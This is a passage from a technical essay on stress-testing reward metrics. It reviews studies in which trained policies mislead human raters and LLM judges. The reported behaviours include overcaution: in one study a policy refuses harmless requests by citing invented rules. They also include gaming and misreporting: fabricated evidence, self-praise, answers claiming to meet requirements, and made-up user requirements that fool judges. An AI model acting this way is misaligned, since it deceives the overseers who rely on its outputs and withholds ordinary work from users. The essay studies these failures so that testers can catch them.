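The starting policy's arguments for wrong answers were weak. They cited made-up, irrelevant evidence, or switched from one answer to the other partway through. After training, the arguments stuck to one side and cited made-up statistics and quotations that supported it. The trained policy's faulty programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters gave up on reading them and relied on their own tests. One of these programs passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the tests in APPS. The starting policy's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its error was easier to spot.

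As a control, Wen and colleagues trained policies directly on the known answers and had raters judge 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, and raters accepted far fewer wrong answers than after training on the imitation rewards. But approval rose only slightly or fell, so human approval can fail to reflect a real gain as well as suggest a false one. On the reading questions, training did not reward good explanations, and the policy's unconvincing ones led raters to mark themselves unsure.

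### A critique of the experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2025), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examine the original study's code and argue that on the reading questions the policy had almost no way to succeed except by persuasion. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, but not the story, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. The policy received only the opening of the story, cut to about 480 tokens, and GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of these shortened texts lacked the information needed to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the policy learned to give the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

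They then repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original policy had stayed near 50%. The pattern they call reward hacking, in which reward rises while accuracy falls, disappeared.

This is one of the three setups, and Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun the human study, so they have no new measurement of raters. They changed several things at once. When they restored the shortened texts but kept the new model and prompts, accuracy fell to around chance, but the reward hacking did not return. The full text was clearly necessary for the gain in accuracy. But this result doesn't fit their statement that the missing text was entirely responsible for the hacking, since changing the model or prompts was enough to remove it. For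 the programming task, they found that about a third of the problem descriptions had been cut short and that programs were limited to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. They did not train a corrected version.

The original authors replied that the reward's flaws were intentional. They had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text, and they said that truncation is common in popular training software. They also pointed out that they never prompted the policy to deceive anyone or explicitly rewarded it for doing so. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper doesn't mention these choices. An appendix table does list the task-specific reward model's inputs without the story, but a reader could easily miss it.

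Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but they doubt that a standard training setup would produce effects this large. Their rerun gives good reason for that doubt, so the percentages in the table are a poor forecast for a well-built system. But the critique does not undermine the measurement of the raters, who had the story and still accepted many more wrong answers from a policy whose reward could not detect the truth. A stress test should expose such a reward, but this one would have passed with these raters as the gold measure.

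Before the run, a tester should show that the policy can reach the right answer and that the candidate metric can reward it. Otherwise, if the policy turns to persuasion, the cause may only be a fault in the training setup. To check the first, an expert or a strong model can try to answer 50 prompts exactly as the policy will receive them, after any shortening. To check the second, the tester can have the metric score pairs of answers to the same prompt, one correct and plainly argued, the other wrong and well argued. If it scores the correct answer higher no more often than chance, the policy can't learn correctness from it.

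The tester should also look at the starting policy's raw answers. Wen and colleagues did not know that the starting model they published chose B 88.5% of the time. A control run on known answers, like theirs, is a good test of the training code. But correctness rose in their control too, so a rise doesn't prove that most of the prompts contained the information needed.

### How often experts agree

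Specialists bring the expertise that ordinary raters lack, and testers usually give them more time. But they often disagree with each other.

In OpenAI's HealthBench, physicians judge whether a model's answer to a medical conversation meets a written criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 29,511 of these cases, nearly all judged by two physicians, and found that the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of them. Because physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, they would often agree by chance, so their 77.5% agreement gives a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.36. In HealthBench's own evaluation, agreement between physicians ranged from 55% to 75%.

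Replacing the strictest and most lenient physicians would barely reduce disagreement. Consistent differences between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. Missing information mattered more. Physicians split on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain and 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain. A tester can therefore reduce disagreement somewhat by supplying the missing context, though this factor explained only about 3% of the variation. Physicians may also be inconsistent with themselves, but none of them graded the same case twice, so we can't tell how much this contributes.

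In *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI had professionals from 44 occupations compare reports, spreadsheets, slide decks and other work made by AI models and by people. Comparisons took more than an hour on average. Two experts who graded the same work agreed 70.8% of the time, counting it as partial agreement when one of them called a tie.

How much experts agree varies widely with what they are judging. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had scientists assess individual points in reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. In *MedSkillAudit* (2026), two experts scored skills, or add-on capabilities, for medical research agents. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) measured how consistently experts applied other people's written standards for sources. *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026) had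 five experts rate diagnoses and treatment advice. In *MKA* (2026), Singh, Yogin and colleagues at Google DeepMind had three experts check professional documents made by AI agents against detailed criteria.

Some of these studies report an intraclass correlation (ICC), roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items rather than differences between raters.

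| Study | What the experts judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | Whether a document meets a checkable criterion | 99.8% |
| *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* | Sources, under two written standards | Krippendorff's alpha 0.83 and 0.69 |
| *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* | Diagnoses and treatment advice | ICC 0.75 to 0.94, for the average of five experts |
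| *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* | Whether a review point is correct | 85.8%, kappa 0.28 |
| *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* | How significant the point is | 59.9%, kappa 0.31 |
| *MedSkillAudit* | Overall quality of an agent skill | ICC 0.30, average gap 13.8 points |

The figures for traditional Chinese medicine look high partly because they describe the average of several raters' scores. If the average of k raters' scores has a reliability of R, a single rater's scores have a reliability of R/(k − (k − 1)R), which here gives 0.37 to 0.76. A tester who plans to use one expert per answer should use these lower figures.

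Singh and colleagues got near-perfect agreement because each criterion states the value, tolerance or property that the document must have, so the experts mostly had to check facts. Even then, an LLM judge using the same criteria passed 7.1% of the criteria that the experts had failed. This approach works only where someone already knows what a right answer contains. It also moves the hard judgments to whoever writes the criteria, and if they leave something out, a policy could meet every criterion and still do poor work.

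### What disagreement does to small gains

Disagreement between experts makes a real gain look smaller and harder to detect. By the agreement formula in the previous section, if two equally accurate experts make independent errors and agree on a fraction a of comparisons, each has a discrimination of √(2a − 1). Ignoring ties, the 70.8% agreement in GDPval corresponds to a discrimination of about 0.64, which means each expert is right about 82% of the time.

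If the optimized policy's answer is better than the starting policy's in 55% of pairs, these experts would prefer it in only about 53.2%. A tester would need about 1,900 comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, compared with just under 800 if the graders never made mistakes. At more than an hour each, 1,900 comparisons would take one expert about a year of full-time work.

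*Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026) reports a similarly doubtful gain. Experts scored the agents' work 0.39 points higher when the agents had extra skills, but the two experts' scores for the same piece of work differed by 0.67 points on average. That difference would not matter much with hundreds of items, but this sample was small. The ICC for a single rating was also −0.15, so the scores gave no sign that the experts were judging the same quality. The study rightly treats the gain as exploratory.

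The amount of noise can also change during a test. In GDPval, experts agreed most about the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's. Physicians in HealthBench likewise agreed on clearly good and clearly bad answers and disagreed on borderline ones, although part of that pattern comes from how Borgohain and Mariathas measured quality. If optimization brings a policy's answers closer to a professional standard, experts may agree less about them. The tester should therefore measure agreement on the optimized policy's answers as well as the baseline's.

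Adding experts to a panel reduces independent noise but doesn't remove a preference they share. If they all favor long, confident reports, a larger panel only measures that preference more precisely, and high agreement can't rule it out. A rise in approval like the one Wen and colleagues measured could be statistically significant even if the rated work had not improved.

### When users and expert testers disagree

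A tester with two human measures has to decide what to do when they conflict. OpenAI faced this decision in April 2025 over an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the automated evaluations generally looked good and that users seemed to like the update in an A/B test, a trial on a small share of users. But some of OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each new model before launch, said the model's behavior felt slightly off.

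OpenAI followed the users' judgment and released the update on April 25. The updated model was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update on April 28 and later said launching it had been the wrong decision.

User approval was a poor gold measure here partly because it resembled one of the training signals. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the A/B test counted the same kind of rating, along with side-by-side preferences and usage. A policy that had learned to please users would tend to do well on both the reward and the test. OpenAI believes the update's combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

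The experts' warning was correct but vague. Testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI doesn't report how often testers felt uneasy about updates that proved harmless, so this one case can't show how reliable such unease is. The company also had no launch evaluation for sycophancy that could have confirmed or dismissed the suspicion. It has since promised to block launches based on qualitative signals even when A/B tests look good.

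In a stress test, the tester could decide beforehand to measure the suspected fault specifically whenever an expert objects, and not to count a gain on the gold measure until the result is in. For the GPT-4o update, this might have meant checking how often the old and new versions agreed with users who were plainly wrong.

### Safeguards for human grading

The most useful addition is a set of answers whose correctness the tester already knows, mixed in with the others so that raters can't recognize them. The set should include wrong answers from both the starting policy and the optimized policy. Hand-made errors are a weaker check because they won't contain any persuasive patterns the policy learned in training. The set also needs correct answers, as in the audit with planted defects.

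The tester then takes the prompts that both policies got wrong, as Wen and colleagues did, and compares the share of each policy's answers that raters accept. With 100 wrong answers per policy, the comparison will reliably detect only a large rise, from 40% to about 60%. Detecting a rise from 40% to 50% requires nearly 400 wrong answers per policy. If the target task has no checkable answers, the tester can use a similar task that does, though raters may be easier or harder to fool there.

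*Blinding* keeps raters from favoring the policy they expect to be better. The tester removes names, mixes both policies' answers in every batch, and shows each rater a given prompt only once, because a rater who has already worked through a question may judge its answers better the second time. Raters may still recognize a model by its style. Patwardhan and colleagues noted that OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. They kept these differences because style was part of the work being compared. A tester who does the same can ask raters at the end to guess which policy wrote each answer. If they do better than chance, the blinding was incomplete.

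Graders with the full source material and no time limit should regrade a random subsample. Suppose the ordinary raters approve 60% of the starting policy's answers and 72% of the optimized policy's, while the careful graders, working on 200 answers from each, approve 55% and 56%. The gain shrinks from 12 points to 1, which suggests most of it came from errors a hurried rater misses. The subsample must include answers from both policies to show which errors are new. Careful graders can share the ordinary raters' tastes, so a gain that remains after this check still needs the comparison on known answers.

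Testers should screen raters before the baseline measurement, because changing raters partway through can change the scores. Wen and colleagues started with 45 readers and 20 programmers, had each judge ten practice items, and kept 35 readers and 10 programmers. They removed people who were careless or who just agreed with the model, and some whose verdicts looked as if ChatGPT had written them. They also disabled copying in the programming interface so that raters couldn't paste the code into a chatbot. Without such precautions, a tester who pays for human judgments may instead get judgments from an LLM that nobody has audited.

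## A language model as the gold measure

An LLM judge can grade thousands of answers at every level of optimization pressure and costs far less than human raters, so many testers choose one as the gold measure. The main danger is that the policy learns to deceive this judge without training on its scores. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at Meta and Yale in which this happened. The gold score kept rising, and one of the policies earned its score by refusing ordinary requests.

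### How the test worked

Like Gao and colleagues, Liu and colleagues used a model's scores as the gold measure. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. It scored each answer from 0 to 9, mainly on how closely the answer followed the user's instruction. Liu and colleagues collected these scores for about 164,000 examples, with answers from many different models, and used them to train smaller judges, which were the candidate metrics.

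The reasoning and non-reasoning judges all started as Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The non-reasoning judges learned to give a score immediately. The reasoning judges learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its scores (distillation). Reinforcement learning then rewarded them for scoring close to the gold judge, but this mostly fixed badly formatted outputs.

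Liu and colleagues then trained three policies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) against these judges for up to 1,200 steps. During training, the gold judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 held-out prompts, but these scores were not used to train them. Liu and colleagues also instructed the judges to treat an answer as very poor if it was crafted to get a high score, because policies had produced such answers in preliminary runs.

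### One warning and one false success

With the non-reasoning judges, the two scores diverged in the familiar way. The candidate score climbed, in most runs to the maximum of 9, while the gold score rose and then fell. Larger judges gave the gold score a higher peak and delayed its fall, but none prevented the fall. For the 14B judge and the Llama policy, the researchers also tried penalizing movement away from the starting policy, at four different strengths, and the gold score still fell.

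With the 4B and 8B reasoning judges, both scores rose. The gold score improved slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000, then much faster. A tester with only this plot would conclude that the reasoning judges had withstood the optimization.

The researchers then read the outputs. In more than 100 examples, the Llama policy trained against the 4B reasoning judge refused a harmless request, cited a rule it had made up to forbid that request, and praised its own refusal as correct. Much of the text was addressed to the judge rather than the user. In one published example, the user asked for a short essay on personal habits. In its reasoning, the gold judge accepted the invented rule as real and found nothing adversarial, and it gave the answer a 9. An answer like this is worth about 0 to the user, so the gold error on it is nearly the whole scale.

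### Why the better judge hid the problem

The ability to reason doesn't explain the difference by itself. Liu and colleagues also trained 4B and 8B judges to reason before scoring, using only reinforcement learning on the gold judge's scores and never showing them its reasoning. Policies trained against these judges got high candidate scores but poor gold scores, much like policies trained against the non-reasoning judges.

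The likely explanation is that a policy exploits whichever errors of the candidate judge are easiest to find. A judge trained only on scores makes many errors that the gold judge doesn't share. The policy finds those first, and the gold score falls. Distillation removes some of these errors and passes on the gold judge's reasoning, including its systematic errors. Outputs that exploit the remaining errors are therefore more likely to get undeserved high scores from both judges.

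Liu and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly, for example by counting the errors each pair of judges shared. They attribute the reasoning judges' effectiveness to access to the gold judge's reasoning. Gupta and Joshi (2026) interpret the result less favorably in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward signals. In their view, the reasoning judges moved the hacking to the gold judge. They list protecting the trusted measure from such hacking as an open problem.

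Two further results fit the explanation. When the gold judge reasoned only briefly, the 8B candidate judge learned to write about 43 tokens of reasoning instead of 982, and the policies' gold scores were worse. Gold scores also declined with a 1.7B reasoning judge, which was perhaps too small to imitate the gold judge well, but they declined less than with its non-reasoning counterpart.

Agreement with the gold judge, which a tester would normally check first, did not predict which candidate judges would produce a fall. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, multiplied by 100, on 738 examples.

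| Candidate judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, non-reasoning, with criteria written by the gold judge | 89.7 | Low |
| 8B, distilled reasoning | 89.3 | High |
| 14B, non-reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning without distillation | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, distilled reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| 4B, reasoning without distillation | 85.1 | Low |

The 14B non-reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge more often than the 4B distilled judge did, yet only the policies trained against the distilled judge got high gold scores. The two 4B judges differed by less than one point in agreement but gave opposite results. The 738 examples came from the same collection as the training data, so they probably included few answers that refused a harmless request by citing an invented rule. Two judges that agree on ordinary answers can still score an unusual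 one differently, or both be wrong about it.

A tester should find out how the candidate metric was made. If it was derived from the gold judge's reasoning, a rise in the gold score is weak evidence of improvement, and the tester needs a different gold measure.

### The deception worked on another judge

Liu and colleagues next ran the Llama policy on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark. Its prompts and judge (GPT-4.1) differ from those in their own test, and the judge compares two answers instead of scoring one. On the creative writing prompts, the policy beat the baseline model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, 89.6% of the time, above Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and o4-mini (79.8%) and just below o3 (92.4%). On the hard prompts, where the baseline is stronger, it scored 39.1%.

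Another Llama policy did even better after training against an 8B reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers. It scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts. Its answers included requirements that the user had never set and that the answers themselves met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's and marked down the competing answer for missing them.

So the deception was not specific to the judge whose reasoning the candidate judges had copied. But gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 both come from OpenAI, and the researchers didn't report results with Gemini 2.5, the benchmark's other standard judge. We therefore can't tell from this test how well the strategy would have worked on another developer's judge, although judges from different families often make the same mistakes. Policies that started from Qwen models also scored much lower on the benchmark, which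 the researchers attribute to the difference in starting model.

The gold judge still missed the deception after the researchers rewrote its instructions several times. They changed the format, content and structure, added rules aimed at this strategy, and put rules in the system message, which gpt-oss-120b has been trained to prioritize. The paper doesn't give a failure rate for each version, so some may have helped a little.

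Retraining the judge might work better, at least against tricks the tester already knows. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) searched a judge's own output distribution for short strings that made it accept wrong answers. Fine-tuning the judge on those strings cut the average number of wrongly accepted answers per training run from 655 to 42. A new search then found other strings that the retrained judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

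### Signs that were visible at the time

Several features of these results should have made a tester suspicious before anyone worked out the strategy. One was that progress sped up suddenly after 700 or more steps of slow improvement. A policy can also acquire a real skill suddenly, so a jump doesn't prove cheating, but a tester can investigate it by comparing answers to the same prompts from checkpoints just before and just after it.

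The policy's outputs also shared a structure whatever the user had asked for, even though a good essay and a good answer to a programming question have little in common. A pattern this frequent is easy to notice after reading a few outputs. If half of all outputs use a trick, a tester who reads ten at random has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing it. If 5% of outputs use it, the chance of missing it rises to 60%, and the tester would need to read 59 outputs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

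The benchmark ranking was also implausible. An 8-billion-parameter model had overtaken several leading systems after about 1,100 steps of training against a 4-billion-parameter judge. A 70-billion-parameter model based on Llama 3.1 scored only 36.4% on the same creative writing prompts. A lead this large in open-ended writing is reason to read the model's outputs, even though small models sometimes beat much larger ones on narrow tasks.

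### What the study did not measure

No human graded the final outputs. The researchers' reading leaves little doubt about the Llama policy, but it doesn't show how much of the Qwen policies' gold gains was real or whether the slow rise before the jump came from better answers. Human scores for a few hundred outputs from each policy, at several checkpoints, would have answered both questions.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) avoided this problem by using school math problems with known answers. Small policies trained with an LLM judge's verdict as their only reward, and the judge never saw the correct answer. These judges were candidate metrics, but the experiment shows how much a judge's false-positive rate can change when a policy optimizes against it. The table covers a policy with 0.5 billion parameters that answered 33% of held-out problems correctly at the start.

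| Judge | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Held-out accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo 2, 7B | 27% | 89% | 21% |

Even the best of these judges ended up accepting about three times as many wrong answers as before. Larger judges did better within a family, but size predicted performance poorly across families. As a control, Wang rewarded correct answers directly, which raised a 1.5B policy's accuracy by 5.4 points but didn't detectably help the 0.5B policy. The 0.5B policy's unchanged 33% accuracy under the 7B Qwen judge is therefore no evidence against that judge, but its fall to 9% under the smallest judge is hard to explain without faulting that judge.

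Measuring the judges before training was more useful here than in the Meta and Yale study. Judges that better separated the starting policy's right answers from its wrong ones were fooled less severely, with a rank correlation of −0.69 over 12 combinations of judge and policy. The 95% interval was wide, from −0.94 to −0.14. Wang checked the judges against known answers rather than another judge, and used the policy's own outputs. Both choices probably made the measurement more informative.

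The answers that these judges wrongly accepted looked normal. In one, the policy solved a problem correctly until the end, where it added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41, and the 7B Qwen judge accepted the answer. A tester skimming such answers would see no refusals and no appeals to the judge, so checking for strange or uniform outputs is not enough to catch them.

### Biases that training exploits

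Studies have found many biases in LLM judges by testing them on fixed sets of answers. Recent evidence suggests that policies learn to exploit a judge's preference for self-praise, for length and, less clearly, for its own model family.

#### Self-praise

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted biases by having a second judge add a bonus to the reward whenever it detected a chosen feature, such as self-praise in an answer. The policy exploited the planted bias in six of eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478.

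After training with the self-praise bonus on instruction-following tasks, the policy scored 23.7 on a strict instruction-following test, compared with 33.3 after the same training without the bonus. On Arena-Hard, which relies on an LLM judge, it scored 10.5 with the bonus and 8.5 without it. The small difference on Arena-Hard may be noise, but a tester who used that benchmark as the gold measure would have missed the drop of almost ten points on the strict test.

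This experiment shows that a policy can find such a bias, but it doesn't show that ordinary judges have one. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) reports a case that nobody planted. After training with one existing rubric-based reward, a policy ended 133 of 541 answers by summarizing or assessing the answer, and 56 of those endings claimed that the answer met the requirements. Before training, the policy did this in 10 answers, one of which made that claim. The trained policy also broke 63% of the instructions about capital letters. A policy trained with another rubric-based reward broke 34% of them and rarely assessed its own answers, so the habit of self-assessment depends on the judge.

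#### Length

Policies trained against a judge often write longer answers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, although the study doesn't establish that the judge's preference for longer answers caused the increase.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Bias Substitution* that penalizing length, the obvious fix, can produce a different fault. They trained a 3B Llama model against a reward model, with and without a per-token penalty. The penalty shortened answers, but it also made the policy express more confidence and answer fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels.

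Lamparth and colleagues also proved that tests on a fixed set of answers can't show whether a bias has been removed or replaced by another, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. A tester who corrects a gold judge for length therefore needs the optimized policy's own answers, and should check them for confidence, flattery and accuracy too. Arena-Hard's scores include a statistical correction for style, but the deceptive Llama policy scored higher on creative writing with it (89.6%) than without it (85.6%).

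#### Own model family

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each write 30,000 answers, trained small "student" models on each set, and had the three large models judge the students. They measured how far a judge's win rate for its own student exceeded the average of that rate and another judge's rate for the same student, as a percentage of the average. If a student's own judge gives it 60% and another judge gives it 40%, the average is 50%, and the excess of 10 points is 20% of that average.

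For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the average excess was 23.6%. It dropped to 8.9% when the judges were closely related to the models that had written the training answers, and to 2.8% when they were more distantly related. It was 5.2% when the large models only chose between answers that others had written, which is closer to optimizing against a judge. GPT-4o and Llama showed almost no bias toward their own students when compared with each other.

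A constant preference for the policy's family cancels out, but it becomes a problem if the policy picks up more of the gold judge's style during training. The judge can't reliably detect this, since the judges in this study identified their own students' answers at about the chance rate. In a separate test on human-labeled comparisons, prompting didn't reduce the bias, but adjusting the verdicts with held-out data cut it from 17.8 to 7.3 points.

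Other work found no sign that optimization had exploited a family preference. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), an optimizer improved an agent's instructions using judges from one provider. The gain was larger when scored by Claude Opus 4.8, from another provider, than when scored by those judges (0.129 against 0.069), though on only 12 tasks. *DRT* (2026) trained a policy with a Qwen judge and had GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash rescore its answers at steps 0, 100 and 200. Their scores correlated with the Qwen judge's at about 0.94 throughout. This gives some reassurance about family bias, but 200 steps may be too few to reveal a weakness that the judges share. In the Meta and Yale test, the gold score rose sharply only after 700 steps or more, and GPT-4.1 also favored the answers that produced the rise.

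## Testing whether a rise in the gold score is real

When several judges agree that a policy has improved, they may all be accepting the same bad answers. The most direct check is to include tasks with known answers in the stress test and compare the gold measure's verdicts with the answer key. This shows how much of a rise in the gold score comes from correct answers and how much from wrong answers that the measure accepted.

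### The hidden-check audit

The audit has four steps.

1. Choose tasks that resemble the target task but have answers a program can check, such as math problems with one numerical answer or programming problems with unit tests. Mix them in with the other prompts.
2. Keep the answer key from the policy, the candidate metric and the gold measure, and don't use the results of the check to train the policy or pick a checkpoint.
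3. At each level of optimization pressure, have the gold measure grade the answers as usual, then run the hidden check on the same answers.
4. Count how many right answers and how many wrong answers the gold measure accepted.

The share of answers that the gold measure accepts, its pass rate, then splits into two parts:

pass rate = accuracy × acceptance rate on right answers + (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate

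The pass rate is the share of all answers that are right and accepted plus the share that are wrong and accepted. The first share is accuracy times the acceptance rate for right answers, and the second is the error rate times the acceptance rate for wrong answers. If a gain in the pass rate is real, accuracy rises and most of the gain is in the first share. The same split works for a gold measure that gives marks instead of accepting or rejecting answers, with the average marks on right and wrong answers in place of the two acceptance rates.

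The gold measure's false-positive rate can rise because the policy has improved, so a higher rate doesn't prove that the policy has learned to exploit the measure. Suppose 40 of 100 answers are wrong, 20 obviously and 20 subtly, and the gold measure accepts 10% of the obvious mistakes and 70% of the subtle ones. It accepts 16 mistakes, a false-positive rate of 40%. If the policy then learns to correct all the obvious mistakes, the gold measure accepts 14 of the remaining 20, a rate of 70%. The number of accepted mistakes has fallen from 16 to 14, so the tester should look at that number as well as the rate.

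Subtracting accuracy from the pass rate shows how far the gold measure overrates the policy:

excess = (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate − accuracy × (1 − acceptance rate on right answers)

The gold score overstates accuracy the most when the gold measure accepts every wrong answer and rejects no right ones. The excess is then 1 − accuracy, so it can be up to 10 points for a policy that is right 90% of the time and up to 80 points for one that is right 20% of the time. An audit on tasks that the policy nearly always gets right will find little excess, even if the gold measure would accept any mistake, so the tester should include tasks that the policy often gets wrong.

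### A model that graded its own answers

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) ran this audit on small Qwen3 models that trained on their own verdicts. In the main experiment, a 4-billion-parameter model wrote four answers to each of 128 school math problems and judged them without seeing the correct answer. Training then made the answers it had accepted more likely and those it had rejected less likely, and the model repeated the process once. The hidden check compared its final answers with the answer key on 1,319 test problems.

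Zhou had the model answer in a short fixed format with its reasoning mode off. The model can solve most problems of this kind when it reasons, but this setup kept its accuracy near 21%, which left plenty of room for wrong answers to be accepted.

Averaged over three runs, the pass rate rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. In three longer runs of five rounds each, the pass rate stayed near 90% and accuracy still didn't clearly change. The table splits the gain for the run with the smallest effect. We calculated the split by combining the judge's error rates in that run with the average accuracy of the three runs.

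| Share of all answers | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right and accepted | 20.1% | 19.5% |
| Wrong and accepted | 51.5% | 72.3% |
| Pass rate | 71.6% | 91.8% |

The whole gain of about 20 points came from mistakes that the judge accepted. But the judge was already overrating the policy by about 51 points before training, which accounts for most of the final 74-point excess that Zhou reports. A tester who looked only at the final excess would attribute too much of it to optimization.

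Because the policy and the judge were the same model, training might have made the judge more lenient without changing the answers much. To test this, Zhou froze the original judge and had it grade wrong answers from before and after training. Its false-positive rate rose from 65% to 89% for the 4B model, from 44% to 93% for an 8B model and from 60% to 89% for a 14B model, though the number of wrong answers hardly changed. The wrong answers had therefore become more convincing. Those the judge accepted from after training were shorter on average than those from before, and they were neatly laid out but had faulty arithmetic.

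The training method might also have caused this effect regardless of what it rewarded. In a control, Zhou kept the method and data but rewarded answers that matched the key. Accuracy rose by 3 points, and the excess changed by less than 1 point. Rewarding the judge's verdicts instead raised the pass rate by 14 points and left accuracy flat. The control is good evidence that the judge's reward caused the inflation. Because accuracy rose so little, the control is weaker evidence of how well the judge would detect a large improvement.

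In this experiment, the model's own verdicts were the candidate metric. Judges that took no part in training played the role of a gold measure, and they also accepted wrong answers. Gemma 3 12B accepted 76% of the wrong answers before training and 92% afterward. By the pass-rate formula, its gold score would have risen from about 81% to 93% even though the answers were no better. A strict panel of three judges also accepted most of the mistakes, but a judge that first committed to its own answer rejected nearly all of them.

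### Where little or nothing happened

The effect was much smaller where the policy started with high accuracy. The table compares the excess after training with the largest excess the starting accuracy allowed. TruthfulQA is a benchmark of factual questions that many people answer wrongly.

| Model and task | Accuracy at the start | Largest possible excess | Excess after training |
|---|---|---|---|
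| Qwen3-4B, math, short format | 21% | 79 points | 74 points |
| Qwen3-8B, math, short format | 32% | 68 points | 62 points |
| Qwen3-4B, math, with reasoning | 84% | 16 points | 9 points |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA | 89% | 11 points | −4 points |

As long as accuracy doesn't fall, the limit must hold because a pass rate can't exceed 100%, although Zhou presents it as a prediction that the experiments could have refuted. The experiments do show that training can bring the excess close to the limit. The third row also shows why a small excess is weak evidence that a judge is reliable. After training with reasoning, the judge still accepted 54% of wrong answers, and the excess was small mainly because few answers were wrong.

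Starting accuracy wasn't the only factor. When Llama 3.1 8B trained on its own verdicts, the inflation was weaker, probably because, as a judge, it accepted only 13% of the policy's wrong answers at the start. With Gemma 3 12B, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs with no significant change in accuracy, and it didn't rise at all in the other two. If 60% of runs show the problem, a tester who makes only one run has a 40% chance of missing it, and a tester who makes three has about a 6% chance. Five runs are too few to estimate that rate precisely, but they show that a gold measure can be flawed even when a single run shows no inflation.

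The inflated Gemma runs also produced longer outputs, and the share that hit the length limit rose from 14% to at least 40%. In the Qwen3 experiment, however, the accepted mistakes became shorter. A change in length is therefore worth investigating, but its direction doesn't show whether a policy is exploiting the judge.

Zhou proposes a warning score that a tester can calculate before training. It is the starting false-positive rate multiplied by 1 − accuracy, which gives the share of all answers that are accepted mistakes. The score is similar to the exposure forecast by Lyu and colleagues, but cruder. Zhou says that it ranks settings by how badly they will be affected. It separates the high-accuracy settings from the others, but it misranks the four sizes of Qwen3. The 8B model had the lowest score of the four (0.30) but the second-largest excess after training (62 points), so a low score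 does not justify skipping the audit.

### Measuring the error rates again

The correction from the audit before optimization subtracts the false-positive rate from the pass rate and divides by the discrimination. It goes wrong if training changes those rates. We again used Zhou's data, for the same run as before, to calculate the size of the error. Before training, the false-positive rate was 0.651 and the discrimination was 0.313. With those rates, the final pass rate of 0.918 gives an accuracy of (0.918 − 0.651)/0.313, or 85%. After training, the false-positive rate was 0.906 and the discrimination was 0.059, which gives (0.918 − 0.906)/0.059, or about 20%. The second figure is necessarily correct because we derived the pass rate from the true accuracy. The first is 65 points too high and would have made a useless round of training look like a fourfold improvement.

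*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction and shows that it remains unbiased when the share of correct answers changes between calibration and test, provided the judge's error rates stay the same. That is a reasonable assumption when the test set is only easier or harder. But optimizing against a judge changes what the wrong answers are like, so the tester has to measure the error rates again on the optimized policy's outputs.

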